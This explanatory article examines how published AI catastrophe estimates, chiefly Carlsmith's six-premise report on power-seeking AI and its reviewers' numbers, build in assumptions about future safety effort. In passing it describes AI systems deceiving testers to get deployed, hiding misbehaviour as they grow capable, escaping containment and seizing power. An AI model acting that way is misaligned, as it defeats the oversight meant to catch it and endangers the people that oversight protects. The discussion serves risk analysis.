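# How Published AI Catastrophe Estimates Account for Future Growth in Safety Effort

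## How a risk estimate can contain an assumption about safety effort

People who study artificial intelligence (AI), and people who make a practice of forecasting, have published many probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of them concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The spread is enormous. When Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, worked for eight weeks in 2023 with eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, the worried group finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptics with 0.12%. (The study counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years.)

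Some of that spread must come from different beliefs about the technology. But a probability of AI catastrophe also depends on what people do, because researchers, companies and governments can make catastrophe less likely by working to prevent it. *Safety effort* means all of that work: research, testing, regulation and caution by developers, whether or not it succeeds. Any estimate of the risk by 2100 therefore depends on some expectation, however vague, of how much safety effort there will be.

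Forecasters seldom state this expectation, and some may not notice that they have one. A worried participant in the 2023 study cut an estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which the participant said had not really been part of the original model. In giving the 21% estimate, the participant had presumably assumed a world that barely regulates AI, without deciding to do so.

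Two forecasters can therefore agree exactly on how dangerous AI would be with little safety effort and with a lot of it, yet publish very different risk estimates.

### The formula

A *headline estimate* is the single overall probability that a forecaster publishes, averaged over all the futures the forecaster considers possible. A *conditional estimate* is the probability of catastrophe given that some stated event happens or that safety effort reaches some stated level. Elementary probability theory connects the two:

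P(catastrophe) = Σ P(effort level) × P(catastrophe | effort level)

The overall risk is the average of the risks at each level of safety effort, weighted by the chance that the world reaches that level.

Suppose safety effort can only be low or high, and two forecasters, Nora and Viktor, both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% with low effort and 2% with high effort. Nora gives high effort a 90% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Viktor gives it a 20% chance, so his is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. His estimate is more than four times hers, although they disagree only about how likely high effort is.

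Nora and Viktor should also agree about how much safety effort reduces risk, since both think that moving the world from low to high effort would lower it by 18 percentage points. Nora's 3.8% is low only because she expects high effort, so it isn't a reason to relax.

Real estimates can have the same structure with more levels. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover in five scenarios with different amounts of political will. His estimates range from 7% to 75%. A reader who accepted all five could still arrive at any overall risk between 7% and 75%, depending on how likely they thought each scenario was (own calculation).

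Now suppose Nora still gives high effort a 90% chance but decides that it would leave a risk of 10% instead of 2%. Her headline estimate rises to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. Petra, another forecaster, reaches the same 11% by keeping the original risks of 2% and 20% but giving high effort a 50% chance. Emil, who thinks safety effort makes no difference to the risk, can also publish an estimate of 11%.

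| Forecaster (hypothetical) | Chance of high effort | Risk with low effort | Risk with high effort | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Viktor | 20% | 20% | 2% | 16.4% |
| Nora, once she doubts that effort works | 90% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Petra | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Emil | any | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Nobody could tell the last three rows apart from the headline alone. With two levels of effort the formula rearranges to

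headline = low-effort risk − (chance of high effort × risk that high effort removes)

which is one equation with three unknowns. A published 11% rules out some combinations (a low-effort risk of 5%, for instance, unless effort makes things worse) and leaves infinitely many others standing. To find out which belief a forecaster holds, one has to ask for the conditional estimates or dig them out of the written reasoning.

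### Growth, response and effectiveness

"They expect more safety effort" can mean at least two things, and people often mix both of them up with a third.

*Growth* is how much safety effort will rise even without a scare. More students enter the field, companies want products that follow instructions, and legislatures eventually address the subject.

*Effort response*, or *response* for short, is how much safety effort would rise if signs of danger appeared. For example, a forecaster expects very little growth but a huge response if they think the world will do almost nothing about AI until a system does something alarming, and then do a great deal.

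*Effectiveness* is how much a given amount of effort lowers the probability of catastrophe. A forecaster can expect a huge safety effort and still think it will fail. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes recognizing a problem from solving it. He gives the example of an apparent fix in which developers penalize a system for lying but may end up with one that tells only the lies they cannot detect.

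Summaries of the debate often combine these beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues list, among the main drivers of disagreement between their two groups, how adequately each group expects society to respond to dangers from advanced AI. "Adequately" covers both whether people act and whether the action works. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a research summary by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, mentions divergent views on humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate, which could refer to beliefs about growth, response, effectiveness, or some mixture. Neither phrase is wrong, but both are too broad to fill in a row of the table above.

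The distinction between growth and response matters because response puts effort where the danger is. The formula hides this difference, since it uses only the chance of each effort level, and growth and response both feed into that chance.

A variation on the example, again with hypothetical numbers, shows how much that matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hazardous, in which case the risk is 40% under low effort and 4% under high effort. Otherwise it is harmless, and there is no risk whatever people do. Averaged over the two possibilities, the risk is 20% under low effort and 2% under high effort, as before.

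- Petra believes in growth only. She gives high effort a 50% chance whether AI is hazardous or harmless. Her headline is 0.5 × (0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40%) = 11%.
- Rosa believes in response. She expects visible signs of danger if AI is hazardous and none if it is harmless, so she gives high effort a 90% chance in the hazardous case and 10% in the harmless one. Her headline is 0.5 × (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40%) = 3.8%.

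Petra and Rosa agree that high effort has a 50% chance overall and agree on how effective it would be. Yet Rosa's risk estimate is only about a third of Petra's, and it matches that of Nora, who gave high effort a 90% chance.

Rosa thinks safety effort cuts the risk of catastrophe tenfold wherever there is any risk, but her conditional estimates would naturally lead a reader to conclude that she thinks it is nearly useless. She should put the probability of catastrophe at 3.6% given high effort and 4% given low effort. The two figures are close because she expects the world to try harder when there is danger, so high effort is evidence to her that the danger was real, even though it also reduces the risk.

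"Risk at this level of effort" can mean the risk if someone *set* effort at that level, or the risk if one *learned* that effort had reached it. Surveys usually ask for the second. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe if certain questions resolved positively, including whether the US federal government would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030. A participant imagining a "yes" might think about the policies lowering the risk, or about whatever had alarmed Congress enough to pass them. Because these thoughts push a single estimate in opposite directions, a small difference between two such conditional estimates is weak evidence that a forecaster doubts the value of safety effort.

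### Two ways of producing an estimate

Where the effort assumption sits depends partly on how the forecaster got the number.

A *premise-based estimate* splits a path to catastrophe into a series of premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The model for this approach is Carlsmith's report, which multiplies six such probabilities to reach about 5% by 2070. Even without a separate premise about safety effort, an estimate of this kind can include expectations about it in the probabilities of several premises, because safety effort can prevent trouble at more than one step.

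This creates a problem for anyone doing the multiplication. Suppose high and low effort are equally likely, and catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, each with a 60% chance under low effort and a 20% chance under high effort, independently once the effort level is settled. The true risk is the average of 36% and 4%, which is 20%. A forecaster who assigns each step its average chance of 40% and multiplies gets 16%. The mistake is in the second step. If the first thing has already gone wrong, the world is probably one of low effort, and the chance for the second step should be 50%. (The example is hypothetical, but Carlsmith warns about the general difficulty, that people may fail to imagine updating on the truth of earlier premises.)

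The other main kind of estimate is a direct judgment, often from *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions about world events. They may also reason through steps, but they submit an overall probability with a written rationale. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. It is hard to say how much weight the 0.38% deserves. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on this kind of judgment covers geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years, and in one large comparison involving superforecasters the average question stayed open for 214 days. A good record on such questions shows calibration and care, but it is little evidence that someone can foresee how governments will treat a technology in the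 2070s, and estimating future safety effort requires that kind of foresight.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts differ. Explaining the disagreement requires only that the numbers represent what people believe, and those beliefs can have a clear structure even when they are wrong. If the numbers do not represent stable beliefs, however, they are noise, and breaking them down would not explain the disagreement.

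### The substitution test

To measure how much expectations of safety effort contribute to a disagreement between two forecasters, one can replace one forecaster's expectation with the other's, hold everything else fixed, and see how much the estimate changes.

Viktor's and Nora's estimates differ only because they expect different levels of safety effort. Replacing Viktor's 20% chance of high effort with Nora's 90%, while keeping his risks of 20% under low effort and 2% under high effort, lowers his overall estimate from 16.4% to 3.8%, which matches Nora's. The reverse swap raises Nora's estimate to 16.4%.

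The comparison is less simple when the forecasters also disagree about how effective safety effort would be. After her change of mind, Nora estimates the risk at 11%, while Viktor's estimate is still 16.4%, a gap of 5.4 points. If Viktor adopts her expectation about effort, his estimate again falls to 3.8%, and the gap grows to 7.2 points. Nora's greater confidence that people would try had more than offset her greater doubt that trying would help. An assumption can therefore strongly affect both estimates without explaining the difference between them.

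The direction of the swap can matter even more than this. In an illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice and Bob disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) will arrive. Alice gives it a 99% chance and Bob 1%. Both put the risk of doom at 60% if AGI arrives. If it does not, Alice still puts the risk at 60%, while Bob puts it at 0.4%. Their overall estimates are therefore 60% and about 1%. Giving Bob Alice's probability of AGI raises his estimate to 59.4%, which closes almost the entire gap, but giving Alice Bob's probability leaves hers at 60% (own calculations), because she sees the same risk whether or not AGI arrives.

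Safety effort can behave in the same way. Emil thinks effort is futile, so his estimate will not change whatever level of effort he is told to expect. Someone who tests only Emil will conclude that expectations of effort are irrelevant to his disagreement with Nora, while someone who tests only Nora may conclude the opposite. Running the test in both directions and reporting both results is therefore worthwhile. If forecasters believe that effort responds to hazard, the swap must also include the chance of high effort in hazardous futures and in harmless ones, not only the overall average. Petra and Rosa have the same average, so swapping averages would leave their entire difference unexplained.

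The substitution test differs from the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues mainly used. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's estimate, and calculated how much closer two people could expect their estimates to be once they knew the answer. One of their best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the middle pair of participants on their ranking, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%. The substitution test measures how much closer the two estimates would be if both people shared an expectation today, before the answer is known. If both already give an event the same chance, swapping their expectations leaves their estimates unchanged, even if the event would greatly change both of their views.

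### Two measures of a gap

"How much closer" also needs a definition, because two ways of measuring the gap between probabilities can lead to very different answers. The *percentage-point gap* is the difference between the two probabilities, and the *log gap* is the logarithm of their ratio.

Sofia is a hypothetical skeptic about the technology itself. She puts the risk at 1% with low effort and 0.1% with high effort. Like Nora, she gives high effort a 90% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.19%. Viktor's is 16.4%, which is about 16.2 points higher, or about 86 times as high. They disagree about both how dangerous AI is and how hard people will work to make it safe. How much of the gap comes from the second disagreement?

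| Swap | New headline | Share of percentage-point gap closed | Share of log gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor receives Sofia's expectation of effort | 16.4% → 3.8% | 78% | 33% |
| Sofia receives Viktor's expectation of effort | 0.19% → 0.82% | 4% | 33% |

The difference between Viktor's and Sofia's expectations about safety effort accounts for most of the gap between their risk estimates, a third of it, or hardly any of it, depending on how we measure the gap and whose expectation we change. All three answers are correct arithmetic on the same beliefs. In percentage points, the gap is nearly as large as Viktor's estimate, so replacing his expectation with Sofia's closes most of it, while replacing hers with his closes almost none. On a log scale, which measures proportional changes, the share is a third in either direction, because holding Viktor's expectation instead of Sofia's multiplies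 either person's risk by about 4.3. The symmetry is exact here because both believe that high effort cuts the risk to a tenth. If they disagreed about how effective it is, the log shares would also depend on whose expectation we changed.

Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how many resources to spend on prevention cares about percentage points, since a 12.6-point change in risk matters far more than a 0.63-point change. Someone trying to understand why two people disagree has reason to prefer logs. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked their cruxes with a logarithmic measure, arguing that probabilities are "more multiplicative than additive". Their measure is more elaborate than a simple ratio and is based on the scores that forecasters earn for accuracy. They also reported the effect of the dangerous-capabilities crux in percentage points.

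Log scales can also mislead when probabilities are very small. One skeptic in the 2023 study went from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, and admitted that one revision along the way had "frankly very little in the way of logic" behind it. The change is negligible in percentage points, but on a log scale this hundredfold increase is larger than the distance between 1% and 20%.

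## Where Carlsmith's six premises count future safety work

Carlsmith explains most of his six probabilities at some length, so his 2021 report is a good place to look for an unstated expectation about safety effort. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, about one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power their designers never meant them to have and get so much of it that humanity permanently loses control.

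Carlsmith worries about *APS systems*, which have three properties. They have **a**dvanced capability, meaning that they beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out **p**lans in pursuit of objectives. And they are **s**trategically aware, meaning that they model the world accurately enough to predict what they could do with more power.

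All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The last column is an interpretation of Carlsmith's reasons, since he doesn't label the premises this way.

| Premise (shortened) | Probability | Product so far | Main expectation about safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Efforts to slow AI stay at the 2021 level |
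| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Same |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Growth |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Response to early warnings |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Growth in defenses, and response to disaster |
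| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit one of the premises, such as one caused by a system that escapes although nobody chose to deploy it. He treats these figures as tentative, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

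None of Carlsmith's six premises is about how hard people will work on safety, which is normal for this argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) condenses the argument into four parts: capable systems arrive, some have the wrong goals, those systems seek power, and humanity loses control. None of these is about safety effort either.

### Premises 1, 2 and 6 hardly use it

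Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is a forecast of AI progress. He draws on investigations by Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that extrapolates from the human brain and from trends in machine learning. Cotra's model gave a probability of more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. A moratorium or a strict licensing regime could make premise 1 false, and either would count as safety effort if its purpose was to prevent catastrophe. Carlsmith remarks in passing that a deliberate choice could interrupt progress toward such systems, but he makes no visible allowance for one in the 65%, so the estimate in effect holds attempts to slow AI down at their 2021 level.

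Premise 2 is similar, though Carlsmith's discussion of incentives does mention that the danger of APS systems might itself push developers toward other designs, which would be an effort response. But he attributes the 20% chance that premise 2 is false mainly to the technical possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful for most tasks, so the effort response has little or no visible effect on the number.

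Premise 6 is a value judgment about how bad it would be for humans to lose control to AI systems against their will. More safety research wouldn't change that judgment.

### Premise 3 assumes decades of progress

Premise 3 uses Carlsmith's notion of a system that is safe in practice. He calls a system *practically PS-aligned* (PS stands for power-seeking) if flawed objectives never lead it to seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. *Full* PS-alignment requires the same in every situation that physics allows.

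People have more ways to meet the weaker standard. They can try to control a system's objectives by, for example, training it on human feedback or giving it only short-term goals. They can limit its capabilities. An APS system that excels at one kind of medical research but is bad at hacking and persuasion could still help cure cancer, and would be much less dangerous than a generalist. Or they can control its circumstances by withholding internet access, monitoring it, and ensuring that it gains more from cooperating than from stealing.

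Carlsmith thinks some mixture of these methods may well work, but he sees a problem with each. Businesses have long-term goals, so they will want systems that have them too. General systems may be cheaper and more flexible than a collection of specialized ones. And any method that works by keeping a system weak becomes obsolete when somebody builds a stronger one, unless it helps researchers find a method that scales.

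Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect AI safety to be harder than airplane or bridge safety. Engineers understand the physics of a bridge, but developers mostly can't explain the inner workings of the systems that machine learning produces. Testing is also less reliable, because a strategically aware system with bad objectives might behave well during a test in order to be deployed. Aviation became safe through many crashes, and an AI failure that actively spreads and resists containment would leave much less room for learning that way. He compares such a failure to an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory, and says that the human safety record at high-security biological labs and nuclear facilities is far from comforting. People at such places already put considerable effort into safety, so this last doubt is about how effective that effort is.

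Carlsmith gives this premise only 40%, in large part because he expects the world it describes to be much better prepared than the world of 2021. He believes that full alignment would be very difficult but adds that "50 years is a long time to make progress". He expects future technology, including AI, to strengthen the monitoring and physical constraints that keep a system safe in practice. He thinks people will probably watch for deceptive systems, and he expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems before deployment, unless a system deceives its testers.

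This counts as growth because none of it requires a scare. Carlsmith never says how much growth there will be, and he doesn't assume that all of AI research will turn toward safety. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, was already an active field when he wrote, but he notes that training a bigger model doesn't require it and that much of the field's work goes into making systems more capable.

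### A comparison of difficulties and a prediction of events

Unlike premises 4 and 5, premise 3 compares how hard two things are to build, which matters to anyone adjusting it for more safety effort.

If researchers spend twenty years working out how to give AI systems reliable objectives and publish everything, safe systems become easier to build and premise 3 becomes less likely. If they instead learn nothing, but a worried company triples its safety budget for the year before a launch, the company may end up with a safe system even though safe systems are no easier to build. If every developer spent enough to make its systems safe, premise 3 could still be true, but premise 4 would be false and the catastrophe would not happen.

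The comparison in premise 3 depends on what people have learned by the time APS systems arrive, and largely not on how much they are then willing to spend. Tenfold growth in safety funding would therefore affect premise 3 only if it produced knowledge.

Safety effort can also affect the other side of the comparison, because better tests and stricter liability make it harder to build an unsafe system that anyone would want to deploy. Carlsmith relies on this effect when he includes regulation and testing among his reasons for the 40%.

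Some safety work might raise the probability of the premise. Carlsmith suggests that something like poor alignment was limiting the usefulness of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model seemed to contain a good deal of medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting it out because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text, not to be helpful. A technique that makes a model helpful and polite in testing fixes that commercial problem whether or not the model's underlying objectives are sound. It can therefore make unsafe systems more attractive and also make safe ones easier to build, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

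Premises 4 and 5 are simpler because they are predictions about events. Any measure that prevents the event counts, even if it is crude, ruinously expensive or very late. For example, switching off every large data center for a month wouldn't help anyone learn how to align an AI system, but it might stop a particular disaster.

### Premise 4 and the response to warning shots

A technology that is hard to make safe need not hurt many people. Carlsmith points out that if engineers had never managed to build planes that stay in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to constantly die in crashes. Companies also have selfish reasons to be cautious. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Market incentives should therefore produce a fair amount of safety effort, even without altruism.

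People would deploy an AI system that later seizes power mostly because it would be extremely useful and would have passed its tests. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. The chimps will design vaccines or win elections for whoever gives them the right rewards, but they would take power for themselves if they saw a good opportunity. Some people would use the chimps anyway and start winning elections against those who refused.

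Competition can also make safety effort fall as the systems become more dangerous. Alignment work takes time away from capability work, so a careful developer with a rival close behind may cut corners, which gives the rival a reason to cut more. Carlsmith adds that if safety work slows developers down, the most advanced systems may end up with whoever does the least of it. But he doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, and they haven't obviously competed by neglecting safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum standard.

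Premise 4's largest assumption about future safety effort concerns *warning shots*, harmful but recoverable failures that could prompt a stronger response. Carlsmith has in mind cases where people catch fairly weak systems lying, escaping a contained environment or acquiring resources without permission. He expects a good number of these warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster. Premise 4 would then require people to see the warnings and still fail to respond adequately, which he lists as one reason for the 35% chance that the premise is false.

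Some people expect far more from warning shots than Carlsmith does. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that keep failing in horrible ways. Carlsmith thinks that relying on this is overoptimistic. One of his reasons is that recognizing a problem doesn't solve it.

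More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehavior humans will catch. Warning shots could therefore become rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem, and developers might conclude that earlier systems had not been intelligent enough to behave well. In principle there might be hardly any warnings, because a system may need much the same understanding to see that power is useful as to see that getting caught would be bad for it.

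Some people will understand the warning and carry on, because they think the risk is small or because they accept it for profit or military advantage. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began paying attention in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and in 2021 the problem was still getting worse. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

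Rarer warnings matter a great deal for any estimate that relies on people doing more safety work in response to danger. Rosa, the hypothetical forecaster in the previous section, reached a low estimate because she expected hazardous AI to show visible signs of danger, and people respond to danger they can see. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at hiding the danger, she is counting on a strong response in the cases where it would be weakest.

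Readers cannot tell how much of the 35% comes from people responding to early warnings, because Carlsmith also gives two other reasons for it. The misaligned systems may be too limited to cause a trillion-dollar disaster, and everyone involved has strong incentives to avoid mistakes on that scale. His estimate implies only that, given premises 1 to 3, the chance that people respond to early warnings well enough to prevent such a disaster is at most 35%.

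### Premise 5 and correction after a disaster

A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and about a sixteenth of what COVID-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate that Carlsmith cites. The world can survive a loss of that size, so there is plenty of opportunity between premises 4 and 5 for *correction*, in which people notice and contain misaligned systems that are already at large.

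Carlsmith's expectations here again include growth. He says the world in which these systems operate would probably differ from that of 2021, with much better means of detecting and resisting bad AI behavior, some of them powered by AI. A system good at hacking would have to beat the computer security of its own time. It may also need money, computing power, factories and human helpers, some of which it would have trouble hiding. Other misaligned systems might get in its way, or they might cooperate with it.

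The rest is response to incidents, about which Carlsmith is sometimes quite hopeful. He expects a serious incident to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changes in engineering practice. A frightening enough incident could lead to globally coordinated bans that would otherwise be out of the question. As precedents, he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a big reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States (an overreaction, he suspects), that nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and that humans have refrained from cloning each other, mainly for ethical reasons.

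Carlsmith also describes how correction could fail. If AI capabilities rise quickly, perhaps because AI systems are doing much of the AI research, there may be too little time to learn from each failure. Safer systems may cost more or perform worse, a penalty called an *alignment tax*, which would handicap even people using well-behaved AI to fight misaligned AI. Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment and turn on humans only after other systems had thrown society into disorder. And unless people address the causes of a failure, containing it will not prevent the next one.

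Carlsmith's 40% applies to a world where people have already had warnings and failed to prevent an enormous disaster. That failure suggests they may not be competent enough to handle what follows, but the disaster is also a far greater shock than any before it. Carlsmith thinks that things would look dire by then, but that the world might still respond effectively.

### How much work the expected effort does

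Carlsmith's numbers put an upper limit on how much safety effort lowers his estimate. If nobody ever corrected a problem and no misaligned system was too weak to cause the worst outcome, premises 4 and 5 would be certain, and his other four numbers would give 19.8%. If premise 3 were certain too, the total would be 49.4% (own calculations). Caution, corrective action, luck and the systems' limitations therefore cut his estimate by a factor of nearly four through premises 4 and 5, and perhaps by as much as a factor of ten when premise 3 is included. Safety effort accounts for an unknown part of that reduction.

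A smaller change is easier to picture. *As an illustration only*, suppose more effort would lower premise 3 from 40% to 30% and premise 5 from 40% to 30%:

65% × 80% × 30% × 65% × 30% × 95% = 2.9%

Lowering the two premises from 40% to 30% reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.9%. Either change might seem minor on questions this vague, but together they remove 44% of the estimated risk.

Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, though, already includes decades of expected progress. The 5.1% is therefore not the risk at 2021 levels of effort, and past or expected growth in effort is not enough reason to lower it to 2.9%. Only effort beyond what he expected justifies a reduction, and nobody can calculate the right one because he never says how much he expected.

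### Counting the same effort twice, or not at all

The 2.9% also depends on the two reductions being separate. Multiplying them is valid, for example, if research makes alignment easier and an emergency response then contains the damage in the cases where the research wasn't enough.

But both reductions could have the same cause. In a hypothetical example, there is a 25% chance that governments create a powerful international AI regulator. If it exists, it keeps unsafe systems from ever looking attractive to deploy, which makes premise 3 false. It could also contain any disaster, which would make premise 5 false. Without the regulator, both premises stay at 40%. A forecaster might lower the probability of each premise by a quarter, to 30%, and arrive at 2.9% again.

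This counts the regulator twice. Premise 5 applies only to worlds where premise 3 came true, and in this example none of those worlds has a regulator. So premise 5 should have stayed at 40%, and the total should be 3.9%.

A forecaster can also leave the regulator out of the estimate entirely. One with a technical background may read premise 3 as a question about the nature of AI systems and ignore politics. At premise 5, the same forecaster may reason, correctly, that things have already gone badly wrong and that it is too late to introduce a strong regulator. Each step seems sensible, but the total is 5.1%, the same as if the regulator had no chance of existing.

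Premise 2 can lead to a similar omission. One could take a government ban on APS systems to remove the strong incentives to build them, or to leave those incentives in place and only stop people from acting on them. Someone who prefers the second reading will leave the ban for premise 4, but someone else may reach premise 4, assume that premise 2 already covered whether people build such systems, and never count the ban.

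Carlsmith seems to avoid both mistakes by counting each response in one place. He lists regulation among his reasons for doubting both premise 3 and premise 4, which could be a sign of double counting, but he takes the conditioning into account. He says that the probability of a high-impact failure "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true. His remark about the world getting its act together is about what people do after the disaster in premise 4, and the warnings that might have prevented that disaster belong in the estimate for premise 4.

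His appendix provides a weak check on whether he deducted for the same response in both premise 4 and premise 5. It restates the argument with three premises, which multiply to 4.6%: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The last premise covers premises 4 to 6 of the long version, which together come to 24.7%. If he had deducted for the same response twice, we would expect the merged number to be higher than 24.7%, but it is lower. Some of the difference arises because the short version doesn't require strong incentives. The check is weak because he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

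### The revision of May 2022

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no reasons or new numbers for the premises in the note.

Arithmetic narrows down a little which premises could have changed. Faster AI progress was an obvious reason to update at the time, and it would raise premise 1. But even if Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, or to about 10% with his allowance for catastrophes outside the six premises. For premise 3 or premise 5 alone to explain the revised estimate, it would have had to rise from 40% to about 78% (own calculations). More likely, he changed several numbers at once.

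A change in when APS systems are expected can also change how much safety work is expected before they arrive. If they arrive in 2035 instead of 2065, researchers have thirty fewer years to make alignment easier, and "50 years is a long time" becomes a weaker reason for optimism. Carlsmith could have become more pessimistic about premise 3 without changing his mind about how hard people would work in any given year. There is no evidence that he reasoned this way, but the possibility shows why timelines and safety effort needn't be rival explanations.

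In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut feeling, which had always been more skeptical of doom than his explicit reasoning. Playing with new language models had startled him, even though he had predicted in the abstract that they would improve fast. Giving his gut feeling less weight was a change in how he handled evidence, and we can infer little from it about what he expected people to do.

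Carlsmith's remarks on safety effort in the same essay are mixed. He observed that the world had been slightly more sympathetic to concern about AI risk than some pessimists expected. He and a colleague had once built a model of AI timelines that included a "wake-up", when the world starts taking AI seriously, and he thought 2023 would have looked like one to them, with a lot more waking up still to come. But he also noted that Google had declared a "Code Red" over AI and that Microsoft's chief executive had announced the start of a race, which people worried about AI had long feared.

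According to the essay, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, because if they did, they should raise it now. By the same rule, a forecaster who has always expected governments to act on AI risk should not become more optimistic when they do so on schedule. If safety effort explains why Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10%, that effort must have looked smaller or less effective to him in 2022 than he had expected in 2021.

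It remains unclear whether Carlsmith's estimate accounts for future growth in safety effort. He left Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2025 for the AI company Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. The titles of his posts from the following months, such as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, suggest work on making alignment easier, the subject of premise 3. Presumably he thinks such work can lower the risk, but that doesn't show how much of it he expects the rest of the world to do.

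## The same premises with other people's numbers

More than 30 people have put their own numbers on Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy invited 12 of them to review his draft, and 21 were superforecasters. They all considered the same argument, so we can see which premises they disagree about. Carlsmith counted on people responding to danger in premises 4 and 5. Large disagreement about those two would suggest, but not prove, that expectations of safety effort matter a lot.

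### The invited reviewers

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve reviews and some replies. Most of the reviewers answered in 2021, on a standard form. For each premise, they said whether Carlsmith's reasoning persuaded them and gave a rough conditional probability. They then gave an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios where all six premises hold.

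Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress, Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Ben Garfinkel is the researcher Carlsmith quoted on warning shots. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Soares (2021) gave what he called quick-and-dirty estimates in his free-form *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been among the most pessimistic organizations in the field.

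The product column is this reference's own calculation.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
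| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% (premises 1–5) | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
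| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
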